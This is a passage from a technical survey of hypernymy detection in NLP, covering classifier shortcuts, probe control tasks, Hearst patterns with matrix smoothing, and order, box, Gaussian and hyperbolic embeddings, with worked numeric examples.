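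On BLESS under the split, Weeds and colleagues got their best result, 75 percent, from a classifier that used only the second word. Subtracted vectors reached 74 percent and joined vectors 68. Weeds and colleagues then built a stricter set from WordNet, in which no word appeared twice in the same position. Half the pairs were true is-a pairs, and the rest were reversed pairs and siblings. On this set, subtraction reached 75 percent and joining 74, against 69 for the second word alone, so using both words added only five or six points. Choosing the word with more distinct contexts as the hypernym gave 70 percent without any training. All the pairs were of related words, so even the extra points could come from comparing how general the two words were.

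Levy and colleagues tested both joined and subtracted word vectors on five data sets, with separate vocabularies for training and testing. Two of the data sets contained only hypernymy, and three covered broader kinds of entailment. They found that both methods failed and that the classifiers were predicting whether the second word was a prototypical hypernym. They suggested that word vectors built from contexts might be unsuitable for detecting these relations.

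How far scores fall also depends on how researchers split the data, because they must discard any pair whose two words land on different sides. According to Shwartz and colleagues, Levy and colleagues discarded about half of their pairs and divided the rest equally, which left small training sets. When Shwartz and colleagues discarded only about 30 percent and used roughly nine-tenths of the remainder for training, scores did not drop dramatically. A lack of training data may therefore explain part of the earlier collapse in scores.

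The validation set, which researchers use to choose a classifier's settings, also needs its own vocabulary. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) found that if the validation set shares words with the training set, tuning selects settings that lead the classifier to memorise words, and it performs worse on new ones.

### Why a linear classifier cannot match the two words

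A lexical split tests whether a classifier can handle new words, but a linear classifier on joined vectors has a limitation that no split can remove. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Because the input is x followed by y, the weights also divide into two parts, w₁ for the candidate hyponym and w₂ for the candidate hypernym:

score(x, y) = w₁·x + w₂·y + b

Here b is a constant, and the classifier accepts the pair if the score is above 0. The first term depends only on x and the second only on y, so the classifier cannot measure whether the two words are related.

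Suppose w₁·x is 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "rifle", w₂·y is 1.0 for "animal" and 0.8 for "weapon", and b is −1. The four possible pairs then score as follows:

| | animal | weapon |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| rifle | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The classifier accepts both true pairs, but it also accepts "a dog is a weapon" and "a rifle is an animal". It even scores "animal" above "weapon" as the hypernym of "rifle", because "animal" adds 0.2 more than "weapon" whatever the first word is. Different weights would not solve the problem, because the two true pairs contain the same four words as the two false ones and so always have the same total score. If both true pairs score above 0, at least one false pair must as well.

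Subtraction has the same problem, because w·(y − x) equals w·y − w·x. Squaring the difference in each dimension avoids this, because (y − x)² equals y² − 2xy + x², and the middle term depends on both words. The squared distance that Fu and colleagues used also contains such a term, the product of Φx and y. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) found that, under a lexical split, adding squared differences to plain ones raised F1 from 0.805 to 0.865 on the WordNet pairs of Baroni and colleagues, and from 0.440 to 0.510 on BLESS.

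A classifier that can compare two words may still not do so. Roller and colleagues tested joined vectors with a nonlinear SVM, which can multiply parts of one word's vector by parts of the other's. Its accuracy still fell from 0.98 to 0.76 when no word could appear in both the training and test data, because memorising common hypernyms was an easier way to fit the training data than comparing the words. For example, in *HyperLex* (2016), which studies how strongly one word counts as a type of another, trained regression models gave a high score to "plant" as a kind of "animal".

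### Traces of Hearst patterns in the weights

Classifiers that had only memorised their training words should have been useless on new ones. Roller and Erk accepted the algebra but asked why joined vectors remained such a strong baseline. They listed the vocabulary words whose vectors were most similar to w₂, the half of the weights that scores the candidate hypernym. Very few of those words came from the training data.

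They then compared w₂ with contexts instead of words, which was possible because the factorisation they had used to compress the counts put words and contexts in the same space. The contexts were grammatical, so "animals such as cats" gave "animal" the context "such as cat". For the classifier trained on BLESS, the six closest contexts were "such as" followed by submarine, ship, seal, plane, rack and rope. Most of the next 30 to 50 were similar. The classifier had found one of Hearst's patterns from labelled pairs and compressed counts, without seeing any sentences.

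The classifier could judge words it never saw in training because a word that often comes before "such as" is probably a category word. But if "animal" often comes before "such as", the classifier uses that fact in the same way whether the other word is "cat" or "sofa". Hearst's method requires one sentence that joins both words, while the classifier adds up evidence about one word from many sentences.

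Roller and Erk used these detectors in a new model. They trained a linear classifier, removed the direction of its weights from all word vectors, and trained another on what was left. On BLESS, the second classifier found mostly "including" patterns, as in "animals including snails". For each direction, a final nonlinear classifier received four numbers: the inner product of the two words, each word's score on the direction, and the difference between those scores. The inner product supplied the missing comparison between the two words, and the difference roughly measured inclusion.

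| F1 under a lexical split | WordNet pairs of Baroni and colleagues | BLESS |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.787 | 0.208 |
| Joined vectors, linear classifier | 0.794 | 0.612 |
| Ksim, from Levy and colleagues | 0.893 | 0.488 |
| Roller and Erk's model | 0.901 | 0.631 |

Which features helped a classifier detect hypernymy depended largely on the false pairs in the data set. Ksim, which includes the cosine similarity of the two words directly in an SVM, does well on the WordNet pairs because many of the false ones are shuffled words with nothing in common. On BLESS, many false pairs are siblings or parts, which are also similar, so similarity is less useful and recognising category words helps more. Removing the detector scores from Roller and Erk's model lowered F1 by 0.136 on BLESS but raised it slightly on the WordNet pairs, where the same words appear in true and false pairs. Removing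 the inclusion term lowered F1 by at most 0.031 on any of four data sets.

### Changing the false pairs

Shwartz and colleagues tested this limitation. Their best classifiers were almost perfect on BLESS, and a logistic regression on joined word2vec vectors separated hypernyms from random nouns with an average precision of 0.995 over the 100 highest-ranked pairs. They then made harder false pairs by keeping the hyponym from each true pair and replacing its hypernym with one from another true pair. This produced combinations such as rifle and animal or salmon and weapon. They added 139 of these pairs to the test data without retraining the classifier.

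Average precision fell to 0.575, and the classifier accepted 121 of the 139 new pairs. There was about one new false pair for each true one, so a method that could not tell them apart would have scored around 0.5. The pairs it wrongly accepted had general second words, such as "animal", "object" and "vehicle". The best untrained measure, which combines cosine similarity with Weeds precision, rose from 0.818 to 0.882. Its initial score was well below the classifier's, but it depended on both words, so a general second word was not enough to give a mismatched pair a high score.

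This test detects a failure that a lexical split can miss. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that a classifier may learn the region of the vector space where typical hypernyms lie, as well as particular words. Their BLESS training data included "device", and their test data included "appliance". The two words have similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned to accept "device" will probably accept "appliance" too. Such a classifier passes the lexical split because it generalises to a new word, but it would still accept "salmon" as a kind of appliance.

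### Probes and control tasks

The same algebra applies to probes. If researchers take the activations for "dog" and "animal" from separate texts, join them and train a linear probe to detect is-a pairs, the probe can only score each word separately. If both words appear in one text, however, a later activation can depend on both and may already encode a comparison between them. Researchers still have to find out whether the probe uses that comparison or some easier cue.

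One easy cue for a probe is the identity of the current word. In part-of-speech labelling, for example, a probe could learn that the embedding of "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using anything about the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). To measure how easily a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict those labels from activations. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, the probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

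They tested linear probes and small neural networks on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model whose word vectors depend on context:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

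All four are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network learns random ones almost as well, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

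Hewitt and Liang's control resembles the test in which Weeds and colleagues paired random vectors with the real labels, but it keeps the real activations and removes meaning from the labels instead. In both tests, any remaining accuracy has to come from recognising individual words.

Probing studies still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The hypernymy results suggest more caution. A probe that has learned the region around "device" and "appliance" could do badly on a control task, where neighbouring words have unrelated random labels. It would then look selective even though it had learned only to recognise typical category words.

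Selectivity can mislead in the other direction too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

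More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut available in a particular data set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching, or copying an activation from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen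 failure.

Comparing activations at the same position, like pairing "animal" with both dogs and rifles, makes the easy cue equally common among true and false examples. For a deception probe, the easy cue might be a word such as "forged". A suitable false example would be a text in which an auditor suspects an invoice is forged and finds that it is genuine.

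## Why sentence patterns beat inclusion measures, 2017–2018

By 2017, researchers could test hypernymy detection on several public sets of word pairs, which differed mainly in their false pairs. A measure that did well on one set could be close to chance on another. In 2018, Roller, Kiela and Nickel compared the main inclusion measures with Hearst's sentence patterns on a range of these sets. After a smoothing step filled in pairs that the patterns had not found in the corpus, the patterns did better than the inclusion measures on most sets, often by a wide margin.

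### What the false pairs test

Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, built BLESS around 200 concrete nouns in 17 classes such as birds, tools and vehicles. They left out abstract nouns because people agree less about how abstract concepts are related. Each noun comes with several kinds of related word, which for "alligator" include the hypernym "animal", the sibling "lizard", the part "mouth", the adjective "aquatic" and the verb "swim". They also added random words of roughly the same frequency as the related ones, and kept a random word only if every crowd worker who checked it judged it unrelated to the noun.

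They then used cosine similarity to find the closest word of each kind for every noun. With the two nearest content words on each side as context, siblings were closest, followed by verbs and hypernyms, then parts, then adjectives, and finally random words. Cosine similarity therefore makes it easy to rule out a random noun as a hypernym of "alligator", but it tends to rank "lizard" above "animal".

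Weeds and colleagues show how much random word pairs can raise a measure's accuracy. They used cosine to identify siblings among pairs from BLESS, and it was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always giving the more common answer. Many of the non-sibling pairs were random words, which have low cosines. On their WordNet set, where all the non-sibling pairs were is-a pairs in one direction or the other, cosine was right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

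The WordNet pairs of Baroni and colleagues, which later papers call LEDS, are also fairly easy. Only about a third of the false pairs are reversed, the rest are shuffled, and none are siblings. A method that can only tell whether two words are related can therefore reject most of the false pairs.

*EVALution 1.0* (Santus, Yung and colleagues, 2015) leaves out random words, and its false pairs are mostly synonyms, antonyms, parts and attributes. Each word had to appear in at least three relations, which makes it harder to guess the relation from one word alone. Five people rated sentences such as "dog is a kind of animal", and a pair stayed in if at least three agreed. The pairs' cosines overlapped heavily across relations.

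None of this tests direction, except for the reversed pairs in LEDS. Kiela, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Image Generality for Lexical Entailment Detection*, used pairs from BLESS to set three tasks:

- In the direction task, every pair is a true is-a pair, and the method has to identify the more general word.
- In WBLESS, it has to accept "owl" and "creature" but reject siblings ("owl" and "vulture"), reversed pairs ("animal" and "owl"), parts and random nouns.
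- In BIBLESS, it also has to label reversed pairs separately from the other false ones.

Kiela and colleagues judged how general a word was by the variety of pictures an image search returned for it. Pictures for "animal" differ more from one another than pictures for "owl". For WBLESS and BIBLESS, they also required the two words to be similar. Accuracy fell from 0.88 on direction to 0.75 on WBLESS and 0.57 on BIBLESS, though part of the last drop comes from BIBLESS having three possible answers instead of two. Using word frequency instead of picture variety gave 0.58, 0.57 and 0.39 on the same tasks.

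*HyperLex* uses ratings instead of true and false labels. Crowd workers rated how strongly one word is a type of the other for 2,616 word pairs, and a method does well if its scores correlate with those ratings.

### No measure won everywhere

Shwartz and colleagues compared similarity, inclusion and generality measures on four data sets. They also varied what counted as a word's context. Some versions used the two or five words on either side, and others used the words grammatically linked to it. In "cute cats drink milk", for example, the grammatical contexts of "cats" are "cute" and "drink". A stricter version used "drink milk" as a single context. They weighted the contexts by raw counts, by PMI, or by PMI multiplied by the count.

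For each set, the table shows the measure that best ranked hypernyms above all other relations. The last column gives the share of true pairs, which is close to the average precision a random order would have.

| Data set | False pairs | Best measure | Average precision, top 100 | Average precision, all pairs | Share of true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | siblings, parts, attributes, events, random words | invCL | 0.54 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
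| EVALution | synonyms, antonyms, parts, attributes | invCL | 0.66 | 0.353 | 0.270 |
| Lenci/Benotto | synonyms, antonyms | APSyn | 0.62 | 0.382 | 0.386 |
| Weeds | siblings | ClarkeDE | 0.91 | 0.441 | 0.502 |

On BLESS, about half of the pairs invCL ranked highest were hypernyms, but over the whole list it did no better than a random order. EVALution was the only dataset where the best measure clearly beat chance over all pairs. Shwartz and colleagues chose the best measure for each dataset by its top 100 pairs, so another measure might order the full list better. APSyn scored best on the Lenci/Benotto set even though it is symmetric. It compares the two words' strongest contexts and doesn't use any information about which word is more general.

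The best measure also depended on which relation hypernyms had to be separated from, and sometimes on the data set. Variants of SLQS, which compares how general two words are, were best at separating hypernyms from siblings in BLESS, while inclusion measures were best at this in the Weeds set. Many hypernyms in BLESS are very general words like "animal" and "object", so they are easy to identify by comparing generality. Hypernyms in the Weeds set are more specific, such as "strangeness" for "quirk".

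SLQS also separated hypernyms from parts perfectly in the top 100 on BLESS, but it ranked only 13th on EVALution. The part-whole pairs list the part first, which puts the whole in the hypernym's place. The wholes in BLESS are specific nouns like "goldfish", so SLQS correctly gives the pair "eye" and "goldfish" a low score. EVALution can include pairs like "eye" and "animal", where the whole is a general word. Shwartz and colleagues attribute the BLESS result to a weakness of the data set rather than a strength of the measure.

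Their reversed inclusion hypothesis was that a hypernym's contexts lie inside its hyponym's. To test it, they swapped the two words in Weeds precision and ClarkeDE. The reversed measures separated hypernyms from unrelated words perfectly and did well in a few other comparisons, always with grammatical contexts. But some of the ordinary inclusion measures also separated hypernyms from unrelated words perfectly. If a formula and its reverse both pass a test, the test shows only that the two words share contexts, not which word's contexts include the other's.

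### Hearst patterns on a larger corpus

Roller, Kiela and Nickel applied Hearst patterns to far more text than Hearst had, using Wikipedia and Gigaword, a large collection of news text. They found about 4.5 million matches, with about 431,000 unique pairs drawn from 243,000 terms.

They arranged the pairs in a matrix with a row for each term as a hyponym and a column for each term as a hypernym. "Animals such as dogs" adds to the count in the "dog" row and "animal" column. The simplest scores for a pair are its count and the PMI computed from the counts. Their best model smoothed the PMI matrix with a truncated singular value decomposition.

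On the noun pairs in BLESS, this model had an average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.19 for the best inclusion measure. About 9 percent of those pairs are true is-a pairs, so a random order would score about 0.09. Because the test used only noun pairs, the 0.19 can't be compared directly with the 0.051 that Shwartz and colleagues reported.

The model also identified the more general word in 96 percent of the true BLESS pairs, compared with 75 percent for SLQS. The size of that gap is less certain, because Kiela and colleagues cite an earlier SLQS result of 87 percent on a slightly smaller selection of the pairs. The patterns still did better than both that result and the 88 percent that Kiela and colleagues got from pictures.

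### Why smoothing helped

Most true pairs never appear in a pattern, even in a corpus this large. On average, each of the 243,000 terms appears in only three or four different pairs. If the corpus contains neither "animals such as hamsters" nor the reverse, the score is 0 in both directions. These scores don't distinguish the pair from a false one or show which term is more general.

A singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple patterns of rows and columns, ordered by how much of the matrix they account for. Truncating it means keeping only the first r of them. The score for x as a hyponym of y becomes:

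score(x, y) = σ₁u₁(x)v₁(y) + σ₂u₂(x)v₂(y) + … + σᵣuᵣ(x)vᵣ(y)

Here each u gives x's values as a hyponym, each v gives y's values as a hypernym, and each σ is the strength of that dimension. With too few dimensions to reproduce every cell, the model has to give similar scores to terms with similar rows. In this invented example, the corpus lists cats and dogs as both animals and pets, but lists hamsters only as pets. The arrows show how the scores change when the model keeps two dimensions:

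| | animal | pet | weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 → 3.5 | 4 → 4.4 | 0 → 0 |
| dog | 4 → 3.5 | 4 → 4.4 | 0 → 0 |
| hamster | 0 → 1.9 | 4 → 2.5 | 0 → 0 |
| rifle | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 |

The score for "hamster" and "animal" rises from 0 to 1.9 because other pets in the table are also animals, while the score for "rifle" and "animal" stays at 0. Unlike a linear classifier on joined word vectors, the model multiplies a value for one term by a value for the other, so a common hypernym like "animal" does not get a high score with every term.

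The scores also depend on direction, because each term can have one set of values as a hyponym and another as a hypernym. For example, "a dog is an animal" can score highly even if "an animal is a dog" does not.

Singular value decomposition is one of several ways to fill in is-a pairs that the sentence patterns miss. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2019) instead places the terms from such patterns in hyperbolic space.

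### Where patterns did not win

On LEDS, the best inclusion measure beat even the smoothed patterns, probably because a measure of overlap can reject the many shuffled pairs. The pattern model can still miss a true pair that never appears in a pattern.

Without smoothing, the patterns also did worse than inclusion measures on the data set from *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*. Smoothing removed most of the difference, so the cause was probably missing pairs rather than misleading sentences.

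Smoothing can't help with a term that appears in no pattern, because the matrix has no information about it. Two years later, in *When Hearst Is not Enough*, Yu, Han and colleagues measured how often this happens and found it too common to ignore. They used distributional models to improve detection, because the words around a term can show which better-documented words it resembles, even if the term never follows "such as".

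### What to expect from a model that reads sentences

Hearst patterns did better than the inclusion measures even though they use only a small fraction of a corpus and the measures count contexts throughout it. This is probably because a phrase like "animals such as dogs" states the is-a relation directly, while overlap and breadth of contexts are only indirect evidence for it.

The classifier that Roller and Erk examined had picked up only part of this evidence, namely which words tend to come before "such as". The pattern matrix also records which terms come after it.

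A language model trains on whole sentences, including those that match Hearst patterns. It predicts the next word after "animals such as" better if it gives "dogs" a higher probability than "sofas", so training rewards it for learning which specific terms go with which general ones. The model also has to store what it learns in a limited number of parameters, which might lead it to fill in unstated pairs much as the truncated matrix does. If so, is-a relations should be easier to find in activations from a sentence whose next word depends on the relation than by comparing separate vectors for "dog" and "animal". The direction for "animal" as a category might also differ from the direction for "animal" as an example of something broader, such as "organism".

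These are only predictions, because a model could complete such sentences correctly without using a general concept of animal anywhere else. They also suggest that a model's categories will partly follow the ones that writers name. Plenty of text describes forgery as a form of deception, which could help a model connect a forged invoice with a white lie. If no one has described a new kind of deception as deception, the model would have to recognise it by its resemblance to familiar kinds.

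## Vector spaces built to hold a hierarchy, 2015–2019

A phrase like "animals such as dogs" shows which word is the hypernym, but cosine and distance, the usual ways of comparing learned word vectors, do not, because they are symmetric. If a two-dimensional embedding puts "dog" at (3, 2) and "animal" at (1, 2), their cosine is 0.87 and the distance between them is 2, whichever word comes first. Using distance to represent a hierarchy also forces all the words under a general term close together. If every animal has to lie within 1 unit of "animal", no two animals can be more than 2 units apart, and the same goes for every noun under "entity".

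From 2014 on, researchers designed embeddings that avoid one or both of these problems. Some trained them on text and others on WordNet's links, so similar scores can mean different things.

### Words as clouds

Vilnis and McCallum (2014), in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, gave each word a region instead of a point. The region is a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a spread along each dimension. A general word should have a wide cloud that covers the narrower clouds of its hyponyms. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is low when most of the first cloud lies inside the second. In one dimension, with centres μ and variances σ², it is:

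KL(u → v) = ½ [ σᵤ²/σᵥ² + (μᵤ − μᵥ)²/σᵥ² − 1 − ln(σᵤ²/σᵥ²) ]

If "dog" has centre 1 and variance 1, and "animal" has centre 0 and variance 4, the divergence is 0.44 from dog to animal and 1.31 from animal to dog. The divergence is lower from dog to animal, which correctly marks dog as the more specific term.

Vilnis and McCallum learned 50-dimensional clouds from about 3 billion words of web and Wikipedia text, without any is-a labels. On LEDS, the WordNet pairs of Baroni and colleagues, KL divergence had an average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the cosine between the clouds' centres. This advantage disappeared when Chang, Wang and colleagues (2017) retrained the clouds on a much smaller sample of 51.2 million words for *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection*. KL scored 0.65 on LEDS and cosine scored 0.70. Across ten data sets, both averaged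 0.26, barely above the 0.23 for a random order.

A cloud's width reflects both how broad a word's meaning is and how many meanings the word has. Among the neighbours of "food", the more general words "drink" and "meal" had wider clouds than "gluten" and "stevia". Frequent words also tend to have wide clouds, so Vilnis and McCallum looked for words whose clouds were wider or narrower than expected from their frequency. "Sadness" and "sincerity" had narrower clouds than expected, while "coldness" is rare but had a wide one because it is ambiguous.

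Vilnis and McCallum also saw a limit to learning from text, because people say "look at that bird" and "look at that dog" but rarely "look at that mammal". They suggested training on a known hierarchy instead, and tried it on two small artificial trees. Most later designs were also trained on known hierarchies.

### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, kept one point per concept and changed the comparison. No coordinate can be negative, and x counts as a hyponym of y if x is at least as large as y in every coordinate. The penalty for breaking this rule is:

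E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

The penalty for "x is a y" is the sum of the squares of the positive coordinates of y − x. For "a dog is an animal", y − x is (1, 2) − (3, 2) = (−2, 0), so the penalty is 0. For "an animal is a dog", the difference is (2, 0) and the penalty is 4. If "cat" is at (1, 4), the penalty between dog and cat is 4 in both directions, so neither is a kind of the other. Taking the smaller of the dog and cat values in each coordinate gives (1, 2), the position of "animal".

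This rule expresses inclusion of attributes. If each coordinate measures how strongly a concept has some attribute, then "dog" has every attribute that "animal" has, and more. The most general concept has no attributes and is at the origin. The rule is transitive, so if the coordinates of "dog" are at least as large as those of "mammal", and those of "mammal" are at least as large as those of "animal", then those of "dog" are at least as large as those of "animal". The rule also expresses inclusion of cases if each point stands for the region of all points at least as large in every coordinate. The region for "animal" then contains the region for "dog".

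The order depends on the choice of axes. Rotating both points clockwise by 45 degrees leaves their cosine and distance unchanged. But "dog" then has a larger value than "animal" in one coordinate and a smaller value in the other, so the is-a relation no longer holds. To use this penalty on a language model's activations, a researcher would therefore need axes that measure attributes, such as Xiong's attribute directions.

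Vendrov and colleagues trained 50-dimensional vectors, called order embeddings, on WordNet's is-a pairs, including pairs that follow by transitivity and instance pairs such as New York and city. They held out 4,000 of the 838,073 pairs for testing and made false pairs by swapping one of the two concepts for a random one. Order embeddings classified 90.6 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 86.6 percent for Gaussian clouds and 84.2 percent for the same model with cosine. Following chains of known links, which requires no learning, reached 88.2 percent, so the embedding added only 2.4 points. False pairs made at random are also easier to reject than other false pairs.

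They also used the penalty to match photographs with captions, treating a caption as more general than the picture it describes. Cosine similarity did nearly as well overall. For captions of the same picture that differed most in length, the right picture ranked 6.4th on average with order embeddings and 9.7th with cosine. An asymmetric comparison seems to help most when the items differ in generality.

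### Boxes and inclusion vectors

In an order embedding, the regions of any two concepts overlap, even when nothing belongs to both, as with dog and screwdriver. Taking the larger of the two concepts' values in each coordinate always gives a point inside both regions. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (2018) instead represents each concept as a box, with a minimum and a maximum in every dimension, so two concepts' regions can be completely separate.

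A box's volume also serves as a probability. Suppose that in one dimension "animal" runs from 0 to 0.5, "dog" from 0.1 to 0.2, and "screwdriver" from 0.7 to 0.8. Dog's interval lies entirely inside animal's, so the probability that a dog is an animal is 1. Dog covers a fifth of animal's interval, so the probability that an animal is a dog is 0.2. Dog and screwdriver don't overlap, so both probabilities are 0 for that pair. Boxes therefore directly represent how much of one concept's cases fall within another's.

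Chang and colleagues returned to raw text. Their method compresses context counts into 100 non-negative numbers per word, so that a hypernym's vector is at least as large as its hyponym's in every dimension. PMI divides a count by the frequency of the word and of the context. Chang and colleagues multiplied the word's frequency back in, which gives:

M(w, c) = log [ count(w, c) × V / (count(c) × k) ]

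Here V is the size of the vocabulary and k is a constant. They approximated each entry by the inner product of a word vector and a context vector, both with no negative values. If the vector for "animal" is at least as large as the vector for "dog" in every dimension, its inner product with any context vector is also at least as large, and so is the count that the product approximates. Each dimension roughly corresponded to a topic, and "mammal" had high values on the topics where "rodent" did, and on others too.

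In these vectors, contexts work like cases, so a more general word has more of them. The order is therefore the reverse of that in an order embedding, and applying Vendrov and colleagues' penalty unchanged would wrongly classify "animal" as a kind of "dog".

Over the same ten data sets, Chang and colleagues' vectors averaged 0.33, compared with 0.25 for word2vec vectors scored by cosine. The score they used multiplies cosine similarity by the difference between the two vectors' totals, so it is higher for related pairs whose second word has the larger vector. Putting word frequency back into the matrix brings back the frequency confound. Chang and colleagues caution that inclusion scores on such vectors may do well mainly because of the vectors' size.

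### Hyperbolic space

All the designs so far use ordinary flat space, which runs out of room for large trees. A tree that splits in two at every node has 1,024 nodes ten steps from the root. In a flat plane, a circle with radius 10 is about 63 units around, so the outer nodes would be crowded together. In the hyperbolic plane, where circumference grows exponentially with radius, a circle of the same radius is about 69,000 units around.

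Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, placed WordNet's nouns in the Poincaré ball. This is a map of hyperbolic space that fits all of it inside a ball with radius 1, by letting distances grow towards the edge:

d(u, v) = arcosh [ 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ]

Arcosh grows roughly like a logarithm. From the centre to a point at radius 0.9, ‖u − v‖² is 0.81 and the denominator is 0.19, so the distance is arcosh(9.53), or 2.94. For two points at radius 0.9 and a right angle apart, ‖u − v‖² is 1.62 and the denominator is 0.0361, so the distance is arcosh(90.75), or 5.20. The path between them through the centre is 5.89 long, only 13 percent longer than the direct one. In flat space it would be 41 percent longer.

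*What Survives Composition?* (Alvarado, 2026), a survey of hyperbolic neural networks, gives a formula for how this changes further out. At a right angle, the direct route stays about 0.69 shorter than the route through the centre, however long both become, so the saving is soon negligible relative to their length. Distances in the ball therefore closely resemble distances in a tree, where the only path between two leaves runs up to their common ancestor and back down. The midpoint between the two points in the example is only 0.87 from the centre, while each of them is 2.94 from it, so the average of two distant concepts lies roughly where a common hypernym would be.

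Nickel and Kiela trained their model only to place linked nouns closer together than unlinked ones, without labelling which noun in a pair was the general one. General nouns still ended up near the centre, because the data included every link implied by transitivity. "Animal" was therefore linked to thousands of nouns in many directions, and only a point near the centre is fairly close to all of them. "Poodle" was linked to little more than its own ancestors, so it could move to the edge, far from everything else.

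With 5 dimensions, the embedding reconstructed WordNet's is-a pairs with a mean average precision of 0.823, compared with 0.024 for flat vectors. Nickel and Kiela found a large gap even at 200 dimensions. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the comparison with the original code and found that most of the gap disappeared at 50:

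| Mean average precision, reconstruction | 5 dimensions | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat vectors, Nickel and Kiela | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.162 | 0.168 |
| Flat vectors, Bansal and Benton | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| Poincaré vectors, Bansal and Benton | 0.856 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.893 |

Nickel and Kiela attributed the low scores of their flat vectors to a form of regularisation they had applied. Bansal and Benton suspected that it had confined the vectors to a ball of radius 1, a limit that only Poincaré vectors need. When they imposed that limit themselves, the score at 50 dimensions fell from 0.889 to 0.106.

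Hyperbolic space can store a hierarchy very compactly, but flat space can store the same one with a modest number of dimensions. Language model activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a model has little need for hyperbolic geometry to save space. Bansal and Benton did not repeat the test on held-out links, where Nickel and Kiela had reported scores of 0.855 for Poincaré vectors and 0.490 for flat ones at 200 dimensions.

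### From distance to cones

Poincaré distance is as symmetric as cosine. It is even possible to shift the whole embedding so that "poodle" is at the centre without changing any distance. Nickel and Kiela therefore needed a second ingredient to judge direction, which was the length of each vector:

score(u is a v) = −(1 + α(‖v‖ − ‖u‖)) × d(u, v)

With α set to 1,000, the score drops sharply if v is further from the centre than u. On the nouns in HyperLex, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for flat vectors. But the score only combines relatedness with relative generality. The pair "leash" and "animal" could score highly if "animal" is nearby and closer to the centre.

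Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, replaced this score with a test of inclusion. Each concept has a cone that starts at its point and opens away from the centre, and its hyponyms have to lie inside the cone. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is:

ψ(x) = arcsin [ K(1 − ‖x‖²) / ‖x‖ ]

With K at 0.1, the angle is about 29 degrees at radius 0.2, 9 degrees at 0.5 and 1 degree at 0.9, so general concepts near the centre have wide cones. Ganea and colleagues proved that with this formula the cones nest, so if "dog" lies in the cone of "mammal", the whole cone of "dog" does too. The penalty for a pair is the angle by which the hyponym's point falls outside the hypernym's cone.

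The cones were tested on is-a links that follow from others by transitivity. The training data always contained every direct link, plus from none to half of the implied ones. The test set had ten false pairs for each true one.

| F1 with 10 dimensions | Direct links only | Plus 10% of implied links | Plus 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat vectors | 29.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| Poincaré vectors | 28.9 | 71.4 | 85.3 |
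| Order embeddings | 43.0 | 69.7 | 84.1 |
| Flat cones | 31.3 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 32.2 | 85.9 | 94.4 |

The first column is the most surprising, because the direct links determine all the others and a program that followed them would have scored 100. Cones and order embeddings are transitive by construction, yet they did badly until the training data included some of the implied links. A transitive rule only helps if training finds positions that satisfy it without admitting many false pairs.

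Curvature may not explain the result in the last row either. Ganea and colleagues started their hyperbolic cones from a trained Poincaré embedding and their flat cones from flat vectors. When they started the flat cones from the Poincaré embedding too, the flat and hyperbolic cones did equally well, so a good initial layout may have mattered more than the space.

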